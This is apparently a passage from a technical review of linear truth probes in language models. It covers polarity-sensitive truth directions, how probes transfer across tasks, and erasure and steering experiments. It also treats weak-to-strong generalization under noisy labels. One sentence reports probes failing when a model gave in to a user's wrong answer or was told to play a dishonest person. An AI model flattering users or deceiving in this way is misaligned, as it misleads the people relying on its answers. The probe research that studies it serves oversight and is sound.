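Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, *t*_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, *t*_P, does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones, where it points towards the false statements. The product τ*p* is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so in statements like these *t*_P tracks whether the city is in the country, regardless of negation. This is the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark had suspected.

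In a four-point example with μ = 0, *t*_G = (1, 0) and *t*_P = (0, 2), a difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative statements has a direction proportional to (1, 2).

| Statement | τ | *p* | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
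| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. If *t*_G and *t*_P are at right angles and have lengths *g* and *q*, a true negated statement scores *g*² − *q*² on a probe trained on affirmative statements. The probe therefore transfers to negated statements if *t*_G is longer, performs at chance on them if the lengths are equal, and gets them backwards if *t*_P is longer. Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem, because the true statements then average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference between them has no *t*_P component.

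Bürger and colleagues tested this account on six topics, each with affirmative and negated statements, mainly in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. When they held out one topic at a time, the general direction classified both kinds of statement well, while the polarity-sensitive direction got nearly every negated statement wrong. Two principal components accounted for more than 60% of the truth-related variation, and adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a large third component. True and false number comparisons, which the model seems to represent as neither affirmative nor negated, separated only along the general direction.

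After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true city statements from false ones, so the model also has features that correlate with truth in only one topic. Logistic regression trained on both polarities reached 94.5% accuracy on new topics but only 70.2% on "and" and "or" statements. The cut-off was part of the problem, because its best value depended on polarity and the scores shrank towards zero in longer statements. A classifier that corrected for both effects reached 75.1%.

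The failure can be much worse than a 20% loss. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction found on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements but only 0.08 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.95 on the negated statements. The cosine between the directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415, which in the four-point picture would make *t*_P about 1.6 times as long as *t*_G.

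The shares of truth-related variance explained by the general and polarity-sensitive directions also change from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it did well only from the middle layers on. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. Each explained about a third at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and the general direction dominated in later layers.

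Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a lasting property of how it represents truth. This fits the shift Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations began opposite and ended up the same. A researcher who picks a layer by its score on affirmative statements can easily choose one that is too early. Vicidomini chose the layer for the negation test that way, and the probe there still swapped true and false on negated statements.

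### Recalled facts and computed answers

A model can judge a statement about Paris by recalling one fact, but it has to work out whether (37 + 15) − 4 equals 48. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks to compare these two kinds of judgment, each with equal numbers of true and false statements. The city tasks all draw on the same facts, so the harder ones require more steps but not facts that are more obscure.

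| Tasks | What the statements claim | Probe trained and tested on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | One city fact, one negated fact, or two facts joined by "and" | Nearly perfect from early or middle layers |
| Counting | How many of two, five or six listed cities are in a given country or countries | Nearly perfect for two cities; AUROC 0.82 for five, and only in late layers |
| Arithmetic | The result of one, two or three operations | Clear separation only for one operation, in late layers |

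Results on the two-city version were similar to those on recall questions, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. Performance began to fall with lists of three cities.

Probes also transferred poorly from easier tasks to harder ones. A probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task. A probe trained on the five-city task itself reached 0.82, so the information was linearly available, but training on the easier task didn't find it. Similarly, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic stayed below 0.65 on three operations. However, computed answers can share a direction with recalled ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three recall tasks, even though equations have little surface text in common with factual statements. This suggests that the number of steps matters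 more for transfer than the subject.

The results for the hardest tasks are difficult to interpret, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models themselves could classify those statements correctly. A model with 8 billion parameters may not have computed the result of a three-operation calculation by the time it reaches the full stop. In that case there would be no truth direction to find, and the results would not show that a direction fails to transfer. The harder statements are also longer, so the effects of difficulty and length are hard to separate. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, and one direction may hold for harder tasks in models that can compute more before they start to write.

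The truth direction also depends on the text around the statement. Most studies show the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also placed the question "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For the recall tasks, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles in early and middle layers, although different wordings of the question gave very similar directions. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy when the question was added, sharply at some layers for simple facts and more consistently for counting. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma similarly report in *How Context Shapes Truth* that the truth directions with and without added context are roughly at right angles in early layers and converge in the middle ones.

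Adding an instruction to judge the statement also improved transfer from computation to recall. With the instruction, the average AUROC on the recall tasks was 1.0 for a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic and 0.96 for one trained on two operations, which had transferred only weakly when trained on bare equations. One possible reason is that the instruction makes the model form the same kind of true-or-false judgment for an equation as for a fact. Transfer to the harder tasks remained poor even with the instruction.

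### A spectrum from general to specific

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the type of truth instead of the difficulty. They tested five types: truth by definition, empirical fact, logic, truth within a work of fiction, and ethics. For each of the first four, they used about 1,200 claims that a language model generated and the researchers filtered by hand. For ethics, they used 4,000 short cases from an existing dataset.

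In Llama-3.3-70B, probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of question they were trained on and generally did well on the other four types. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. The same probes scored only about 0.55 when the model had given in to a user's wrong answer or when the prompt told it to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

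Ying and colleagues argue that a model has some truth directions that work for all kinds of statement, some that work for several kinds, and some that work for only one. A probe trained on a single dataset finds a mixture of these. If it fails on other datasets, that shows only that the training data did not isolate a general direction, which may still exist.

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine of the angle between their weights, and this turned out to be a poor guide to transfer. Activations vary a lot along a small number of directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. The weights a probe puts on those others barely affect its scores but do affect the cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

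cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A · *w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the weights are (1, 10) and (1, −10). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, so the probes appear nearly opposite. If the two activation coordinates are uncorrelated in the test data, with variances of 1 and 0.0001, the Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or +0.98, and the probes classify nearly every statement the same way.

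Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it looks, because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so a probe with closely correlated scores will also do well. The measure is therefore better for explaining failed transfer than for predicting it, since training the second probe requires correct labels from the new domain.

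### Erasing and steering

Ying and colleagues showed that truth directions of different generality coexist by deleting some and testing what remained. Replacing each activation *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, where *v* is a direction of length 1, removes everything a linear probe could use along *v*. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction, trained another on the remainder, and repeated the process. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of cases correctly, depending on the domain, and the next few also did well in every domain. They then deleted these directions, along with those shared by several domains, and trained a separate probe on each domain. Each probe still did well on its own domain but was close to guessing on the others.

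A second experiment looked for truth directions shared by some domains but not all. The researchers used an erasure method called LEACE to remove everything linearly predictive of truth in one domain, then retrained the probes. Probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own domains, so each had information that the erased domain did not use. Transfer between some pairs of domains was unaffected, but between others it fell to chance. A model of shared directions fitted to these results put the most weight on directions common to three to six domains, and less on those common to all or specific to one.

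The general direction worked poorly for steering the model toward correct answers. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer). Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that a general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses the specific ones. The test may also have put the general direction at a disadvantage, because all the questions were factual and that direction had also been fitted to cases where the model gives in to users.

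Marks and Tegmark's directions had much larger effects across topics, but their model was labelling statements TRUE or FALSE, which is closer to what a truth probe measures than producing a name or a date. A probe can still read answers from the activations when steering has weak effects, but those weak effects are evidence against the idea that the model uses one general truth feature whenever it answers.

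### The case for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, that a model has several "geometries of truth", which depend on the task and cannot be reconciled. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets. Three contained general-knowledge questions, and the others covered reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main results are for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer elsewhere, especially to or from biology and mathematics.

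Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal. This loose use of the term favors their thesis. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that makes each probe rely on few dimensions, and found that most pairs of tasks shared under 15% of the dimensions they used. This is weak evidence for separate features, because when several dimensions carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest more or less arbitrarily.

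Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that task. The best weighted combination of six separate probes also did substantially worse, even though they chose the weights using labels from the seventh task. A more complex probe with 16 sub-networks did no better. Ying and colleagues answer the argument from cosines by showing that the ordinary cosine is a bad measure, but that does not explain these failures, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly as AUROC.

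### What divides the two views

Joint training cannot show whether different kinds of question share a truth direction, though Ying and colleagues rely on it for the domains where transfer fails. Suppose that truth shows up only in the first coordinate of the activations for history questions and only in the second for arithmetic. A probe with weights (1, 1) then classifies both perfectly, although the two have no truth feature in common. Azizian and colleagues found this pattern across seven tasks. A probe trained on all of them at once did nearly as well as the separate probes, and so did a probe made by adding the separate probes' weights. They took this as evidence that the directions were orthogonal, while Ying and colleagues took a similar success as evidence of a general direction.

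Success on a kind of question absent from training is much better evidence of a shared feature than success on a kind that was included. Transfer across the five types of simple statement, and from one-step arithmetic to city facts, is good evidence of such a feature. There is little evidence of one that covers general knowledge, biology and word problems. The number of training tasks may also matter. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), cited by Ying and colleagues, reports that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Six tasks may be too few to cancel out the features specific to each.

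Another difference between the studies is that the work on statements probed the model as it read claims someone else had written, while Azizian and colleagues probed answers the model had produced. The model's wrong answers came mostly on questions where it was uncertain or misled, so a probe for correctness may pick up signs of difficulty, which probably differ between a biology question and a word problem. Neither line of work has made the clean comparison, which would give one model the same questions both as statements to read and as questions to answer.

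Vicidomini's study of small models adds some evidence that the truth direction shifts with the material. The study takes pairs of sentences, one true and one false, that differ in one word, and finds the direction along which the differences within pairs are largest. It then compares this direction with an ordinary trained probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Material | Dominant direction (AUROC) | Trained probe (AUROC) | Gap |
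|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from two mixed datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini interprets the gap as a measure of dimensionality, with truth taking up roughly one dimension for facts the model knows and more for unknown or mixed material. But a trained linear probe also scores statements along a single direction, so the gap doesn't show how many directions there are. It shows how far the most prominent difference between true and false sentences lies from the best available boundary. This distance grew most when the material was mixed, which supports Ying and colleagues' view that the directions are partly shared.

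The study also fitted a separate direction for each of 33 relations, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer. The pattern of angles among these directions was similar across all 14 models, with an average correlation of about 0.8 after correcting for measurement noise. So the differences between kinds of fact are unlikely to be accidents of fitting. All 33 relations are recalled facts, and Vicidomini makes a prediction about arithmetic but does not test it.

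### Labels from one kind of question, used on another

Suppose a supervisor can label facts about cities and products but needs answers to calculations. Even if every label is correct, a probe trained on the facts may learn a direction that fails on calculations. A researcher can measure this failure separately from label errors by training a probe on correctly labeled facts and testing it on calculations with known answers. If that probe scores 0.57, as in the step from two cities to five, there is little reason to expect a probe trained on weak labels to do better.

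Some precautions require no extra supervision. Adding the negation of each labelled statement, with its label flipped, cancels the polarity-sensitive direction. It doesn't correct the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, both that statement and its negation will have the wrong label. Using equal numbers of statements from each topic helps to cancel topic-specific features. The prompt should be the same in training and use. The layer should be one where probes transfer between kinds of question, which need not be the earliest layer with a high score.

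Labels from several kinds of question are better than the same number from one kind, particularly if some of the questions involve as many steps as the target questions. The supervisor may be unable to label questions with that many steps, but activations from the target questions can still help, because computing the covariance matrix Σ requires no labels. A researcher can also train one probe on geography and another on simple arithmetic, then correlate their scores on the target questions. A low correlation means that at least one probe does not track truth on those questions, but a high correlation is only weak evidence that both do, since they may track the same wrong feature.

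A probe's cut-off can fail on a new task even when the probe still ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Azizian and colleagues tested probes on tasks left out of their training, using the usual cut-off. The probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter calibration method lowered the average to 9%, but it also lowered the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

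A small set of target questions with trusted answers is therefore worth collecting. Fifty would be enough to expose a probe that scores false answers above true ones on the new questions, like the one that scored 0.08 on negations. Reversing that probe's sign would raise its score to 0.92. But fifty questions are too few to distinguish an AUROC of 0.57 from guessing, because with 25 true and 25 false cases, chance alone moves the figure by about 0.08 in either direction.

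## Which label errors a linear probe can see past

A supervisor who is right on 80% of questions may get the other 20% wrong through slips that could have happened on any question, or through a single misconception. A linear probe with enough labels can average out the slips, but it may learn the misconception. Statisticians classify label errors by what the chance of an error depends on.

| Kind of error | Chance of a wrong label depends on | Example |
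|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Nothing | A labeller who sometimes presses the wrong key |
| Class-dependent flips | Whether the statement is true or false | A cautious labeller who marks many true statements false |
| Question-dependent errors | What the statement is about | A labeller who believes common myths about nutrition |

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, cover all of these with one formula. Let η be the probability that a statement with given activations is true. Let ρ₁ be the chance that the supervisor mislabels such a statement if it is true, and ρ₀ the chance if it is false. The probability that its label is "true" is then

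η̃ = η(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − η)ρ₀

With unlimited labels, the best classifier for the labels answers "true" wherever η̃ is above one half. The label errors do no lasting harm if this classifier gives the same answers as the best classifier for the truth, which answers "true" wherever η is above one half.

### Random flips

If every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong, the formula becomes

η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

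If 20% of labels are flipped, a statement that is true with probability 0.9 is labelled "true" with probability 0.74, and a statement at 0.5 stays at 0.5. Other probabilities also move towards one half, but none crosses it as long as the flip rate ρ is below one half, so the best boundary stays where it was.

When a difference-of-means probe is trained on a balanced dataset with 20% of labels flipped at random, the statements labelled "true" average 0.8μ₊ + 0.2μ₋ and those labelled "false" average 0.2μ₊ + 0.8μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of true and false statements. Their difference is 0.6(μ₊ − μ₋), which has the right direction but 60% of the original length. The shorter vector is harder to distinguish from sampling noise, so at a flip rate of ρ the probe needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels, which is about 3 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

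Random flips also make it possible to estimate a probe's true error rate without correct answers:

true error = (disagreement with new labels − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

If 20% of new labels are flipped at random and a probe disagrees with 23% of all the new labels, the probe's error rate is 5%. This calculation is valid only if the researcher knows the flip rate ρ and the flips are random.

### Flips that depend on the class

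Suppose a cautious supervisor never marks a false statement true but marks 40% of true statements false. Then η̃ = 0.6η, which is above one half only if η is above 0.83, so a probe trained on these labels will also call too few statements true. It still ranks statements correctly, because η̃ rises with η whenever the error rates ρ₀ and ρ₁ add up to less than 1. Its AUROC therefore need not fall, and a small set of trusted answers is enough to correct the cut-off.

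Even random label flips can misplace the cut-off of a probe fitted by linear discriminant analysis (LDA) if true and false statements are not equally common. Cannings and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed classes, LDA still finds the right direction at any flip rate below one half, but that with classes of unequal size its cut-off is right only by coincidence. In one of their examples, one class makes up 10% of cases and 30% of labels are flipped at random. The best possible classifier has an error rate of 7.0% and misses 54% of the rare class. By their formula, LDA with unlimited data has an error rate of about 8.6% and misses 84% of the rare class.

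### Errors that depend on the question

Error rates can vary widely between questions without moving the best boundary. A supervisor might mislabel 5% of statements about geography and 40% of those about medicine. If the rate within each subject is the same for true and false statements, η̃ still crosses one half where η does. More generally, where the activations determine whether a statement is true, the best boundary stays the same as long as the supervisor is right more than half the time on statements with those activations.

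A misconception breaks this condition. If the supervisor is wrong about 80% of nutrition claims and the activations separate nutrition from other subjects, the best classifier for the labels will get most nutrition claims wrong, however many labels it is trained on. A linear probe may do better because it is less flexible. If it can't curve its boundary around the nutrition claims, it may classify them by the direction that works for other subjects. But it may also tilt the whole boundary to fit some of the errors.

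Whether an error counts as random for a probe depends on the activations. Even if a supervisor makes the same mistake every time it gets a particular question, the probe can average out such mistakes as it would random label flips, provided nothing in the activations predicts which questions produce them.

### A truth feature and a belief feature

A small example shows how much this matters. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, with both equally common, and let *b* be +1 or −1 according to what the supervisor believes. The supervisor is right 80% of the time on both kinds of statement, and the labels equal *b*. The activations contain two numbers, a truth feature and a belief feature:

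*h* = (2*t* + noise, *s* · *b* + noise)

Each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number *s* sets how easily a probe can read the supervisor's belief from the activations.

LDA divides the difference between the two label groups by the variance within them. Among statements labelled "true", *t* averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the truth feature averages 1.2 and the belief feature averages *s*. For those labelled "false", the averages are −1.2 and −*s*. The truth feature's variance within each group is 3.56, of which 1 is noise and 2.56 comes from true and false statements sharing a label. The belief feature's variance is 1, and the two features are uncorrelated within each group. The probe's weights are therefore proportional to

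*w* = (1.2/3.56, *s*/1) ≈ (0.34, *s*)

A true statement scores 0.67 + *s*² on average if the supervisor is right about it and 0.67 − *s*² if the supervisor is wrong, with a standard deviation σ = √(0.11 + *s*²). Writing Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, the probe's accuracy is

0.8 Φ((0.67 + *s*²)/σ) + 0.2 Φ((0.67 − *s*²)/σ)

For *s* = 0.5 this is 0.8 × 0.937 + 0.2 × 0.759, or about 90%.

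| *s* | Accuracy of the probe trained on weak labels | Its accuracy on disagreement cases | Its agreement with the labels | Accuracy of a ground-truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 78.6% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 90.2% | 75.9% | 79.8% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 5.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

Truth is equally separable in all three cases, as the last column shows, and the supervisor makes the same errors. The cases differ only in how readable the supervisor's belief is. At *s* = 2 the probe is almost a copy of the supervisor. These figures assume unlimited labels, so collecting more labels would not improve them.

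At *s* = 0.5, the belief feature alone predicts the supervisor's answer only 69% of the time, but it lowers the probe's accuracy by 7.5 points while raising its agreement with the labels by just 1.2 points. A researcher who tracked only that agreement would hardly notice the difference. A later section covers whether real models contain such a feature.

Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real activations from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family as it read science questions. Each supervisor was a linear probe that used only the first *k* numbers in the activations. The student was a probe on all the numbers, so it could copy any supervisor exactly. The student did little better than its supervisors and agreed with them more often than they were right. When the supervisors' errors were replaced with random flips at the same accuracy, the student became much more accurate than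 its labels. Burns and colleagues also randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student then performed about as well as that supervisor had before the flips, so it removed the added noise but kept the systematic errors.

In an extreme version, models fine-tuned on prompts that stated the supervisor's answer had an average performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks.

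### A bound based on disagreement

A student that learns the truth has to disagree with its labels wherever they are wrong. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a guarantee. Write *f*\* for the correct answers, *f*_w for the supervisor's and *f*_s for the student's, all as numbers, and let D(*f*, *g*) be the average squared difference between *f* and *g*. Their bound is

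D(*f*_s, *f*\*) ≤ D(*f*_w, *f*\*) − D(*f*_s, *f*_w)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the student's remaining disagreement with the weak labels.

The proof treats training as a projection. The functions that a linear head can compute form a convex set, because any weighted average of two linear functions is also linear. Training with squared loss picks the function in this set that is closest to the weak labels. Since *f*\* − *f*_w is the sum of *f*\* − *f*_s and *f*_s − *f*_w, squaring and averaging gives

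D(*f*_w, *f*\*) = D(*f*_s, *f*\*) + D(*f*_s, *f*_w) + 2A

where A is the average of (*f*\* − *f*_s)(*f*_s − *f*_w). The bound follows if A is not negative. To check this, move the student a small fraction ε of the way towards the truth. If the head can represent the truth, convexity keeps the moved function in the set. The student was already the closest function to the labels, so the move cannot bring it closer:

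ε² D(*f*_s, *f*\*) + 2εA ≥ 0

Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero leaves A ≥ 0.

For a linear head with no limit on its weights, a small step away from the truth also stays in the set, so A is exactly zero and the improvement equals the misfit. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments with simulated data and molecular properties, the improvement and the misfit matched closely.

The two-feature example without noise illustrates the bound. If the activations contain only *t*, the best fit to the labels is 0.6*t*. The supervisor's squared error is 0.8, because it is off by 2 on a fifth of the statements. The misfit is 0.64, which leaves the student with a squared error of 0.16. Since 0.6*t* always has the right sign, the student classifies every statement correctly. If the activations also contain *b*, the head copies the supervisor and the misfit is zero. The bound then guarantees only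 that the student is no worse than the supervisor, even though truth is still perfectly separable.

The bound also assumes squared loss, unlimited labels and a head that can represent the truth exactly, and a probe may not meet these conditions. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two, but the error terms can be large. If the best head has a squared error of 0.01, for example, the added term is on the order of its square root, 0.1. When they swapped the strong and weak models in their simulations, misfit matched the accuracy the student lost, because the student could no longer represent the truth well. A large misfit therefore indicates a gain in accuracy only if there is separate evidence that the truth is linearly encoded. Calculating the bound also requires the supervisor's error, which a researcher can't measure without correct answers.

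Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved a similar bound for classification with cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression. Here the misfit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, and the proof requires the student to minimise it in the opposite order from ordinary logistic regression. The proof also requires the supervisor to give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because hard yes-or-no labels would make the reversed divergence infinite. The student must also combine many logistic classifiers, because an average of logistic classifiers is not a logistic classifier. In the experiments, combining 100 was enough for the bound to describe the gains well. The bound does not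 cover an ordinary logistic probe trained on yes-or-no labels.

### What the student inherits

When a student probe is trained by least squares, its predictions depend linearly on its training labels. If the weak labels are the correct answers plus some errors, the student's predictions therefore equal those of a probe trained on the correct answers plus those of a probe trained in the same way on the errors alone. The student inherits an error pattern to the extent that a linear probe could predict it from the activations.

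*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) made this more precise for models with limited data. It separates each model's principal directions, which can be measured reliably from that data, from the rest. The student inherits errors that its own principal directions cover but the supervisor's don't. These can come from features the supervisor lacks as well as from false beliefs. Suppose the answers depend on a biology feature and a chemistry feature, and the supervisor can use only the biology one. Its labels then contain no chemistry signal, and a student with a separate chemistry feature learns to ignore that feature. If the student instead has one truth feature that covers both subjects, the biology labels are enough to find it. Which errors a probe can correct therefore depends partly on how well a single truth direction holds across subjects.

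Xue and colleagues can compute the overlap between the two sets of directions without any labels for the task. In tests on 150 small transformers and 52 language models, the overlap correlated strongly with how well the student models did. It predicts which pairs of models will work better, but not whether a given answer is right.

More labels do not remove inherited errors. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, compared two supervisors in a linear regression setting. One gives correct answers plus random noise, and the other uses slightly wrong weights. A student trained on the noisy answers is right on average and just needs more data. For the biased supervisor, they proved that

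student's error ≥ (1/(1 + *c*))² × supervisor's squared bias + (*c*/(1 + *c*))² × pretrained model's squared bias

where *c* is how strongly training pulls the student back towards the pretrained model. I leave out a further term that is never negative.

At *c* = 0 the student keeps all of the supervisor's bias, and a larger *c* replaces part of that bias with the pretrained model's own.

### Fitting every label and still generalising

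Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, constructed a case in which a student answers almost all new questions correctly, even though it has the capacity to copy its supervisor exactly and fits every weak label in its training set. This combination of a perfect fit to faulty labels and good performance on new cases is called benign overfitting.

The supervisor is a linear classifier trained on *n* correct labels. It labels a larger set of *m* examples, and the student trains on those labels. Both have more features than training examples, so many different sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. Each uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent also approaches when it starts from zero.

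The result depends on a few features having high variance and a very large number having low variance. The sign of one high-variance feature, the truth feature, gives the correct answer. The supervisor uses a subset of the student's features, in which the high-variance ones stand out less. A high-variance feature can fit labels with little weight, so the student relies on the truth feature to fit whatever signal the labels contain. It fits the supervisor's errors with tiny weights spread over the low-variance features, and these contributions mostly cancel on a new question.

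The student's accuracy on new questions is

½ + (1/π) arctan(signal/noise)

where signal is the size of the truth feature's contribution to the score and noise is the standard deviation of everything else. A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

Wu and Sahai let the sizes grow together to find out when the ratio becomes large. The student has *n*^*p* features, of which *n*^*r* have high variance and together account for a share *n*^(−*q*) of the total. The supervisor has its own values, *q*_w and *r*_w. With *m* = *n*^*u* weak labels, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if

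*u* > *q*_w + *r*_w − min(1 − *r*, *p* + 1 − 2(*q* + *r*))

and 50% if *u* is below that threshold. The less the useful features stand out for the supervisor, the more weak labels the student needs. In some of these cases, the supervisor's own accuracy approaches 50%. Its answers lean towards the truth so slightly that they look like guesses, but a large number of them still reveals the direction.

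This setting is favourable because the truth lies along a prominent direction, the supervisor's errors lie mostly along directions that are not prominent in the student, and the theorem limits the number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the supervisor if the supervisor's error direction is moderately prominent in the student and there are enough labels, or if labels far outnumber features. A probe on 4,096 numbers could fit 2,000 labels in the way they describe, but with 40,000 they would expect it to imitate the supervisor. They add that in practice truth rarely lines up exactly with one high-variance direction, so accuracy should change between intermediate levels instead of jumping from 50% to 100%.

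Training for longer can also raise a good student's error to nearly that of its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a small nonlinear network trained on labels from a linear supervisor. When data was plentiful, the student reached almost zero error on new cases while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. In the paper's experiments, training the student until it fit every label brought its error back up close to the supervisor's.

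### The effect of pretraining

In Yao and colleagues' theorem, the student has to find a direction *v*\* that determines the correct answer, *f*(*v*\* · *x*), where *f* is a known nonlinear function. The supervisor uses a somewhat wrong direction, and the student adjusts its own unit direction *w* by gradient descent on the supervisor's labels. A random start fails because *f* has no simple linear or quadratic trend to follow and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with *v*\*.

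They model pretraining as finding the direction along which the data vary most. If this gives *w* a cosine of at least some threshold τ with *v*\*, the gradient *g* of the average loss on the weak labels satisfies

*g* · (*w* − *v*\*) ≥ μ‖*w* − *v*\*‖² − φ‖*w* − *v*\*‖

Here μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can distort the gradient. The pull is certain to win as long as the student's distance from the truth is more than φ/μ. After *T* steps, the student's expected squared distance from the truth is at most

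*k*(2 − 2τ) + (1 − *k*)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), with *k* = (1 − δμ/*d*)^*T*

plus a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions *d* grows. The step size is δ/*d*, and G limits the randomness of individual steps. At the start, *k* is 1 and the bound is the squared distance at the edge of the region where the pull works. Each step shifts weight to the other term, a floor set by the step size and the supervisor's bias. This warm-start theorem requires the data to have a detectable main direction that is close enough to the truth, a supervisor with limited bias, and small steps.

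For three example functions, the region that the proof guarantees extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, although simulations suggest about 50 degrees. The theorem also bounds the student's distance from the truth, but a good enough supervisor could still be closer. It is of little use for ordinary linear probes, because their starting weights matter much less. Pretraining matters for these probes because it shapes the activations.

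The experiments used a linear head on frozen activations from 154 checkpoints (saved snapshots) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models with about 1 billion parameters from the same families served as supervisors. The task was to tell the preferred answer from the rejected one in two datasets, CAI-Harmless for harmlessness and HH-RLHF for helpfulness. Each dataset provided 4,000 examples for the supervisor's labels, 4,000 for training on correct labels and 4,000 for testing. For Pythia, the early failures lasted for roughly the first 15 checkpoints, and accuracy eventually levelled off.

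For the first 50 checkpoints, the researchers compared the student's accuracy with a ground-truth probe's accuracy and with evaluation loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. R² is the share of the variation in the student's accuracy that each measure accounts for.

| Model and dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 |
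| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases, and evaluation loss was very slightly better in the other.

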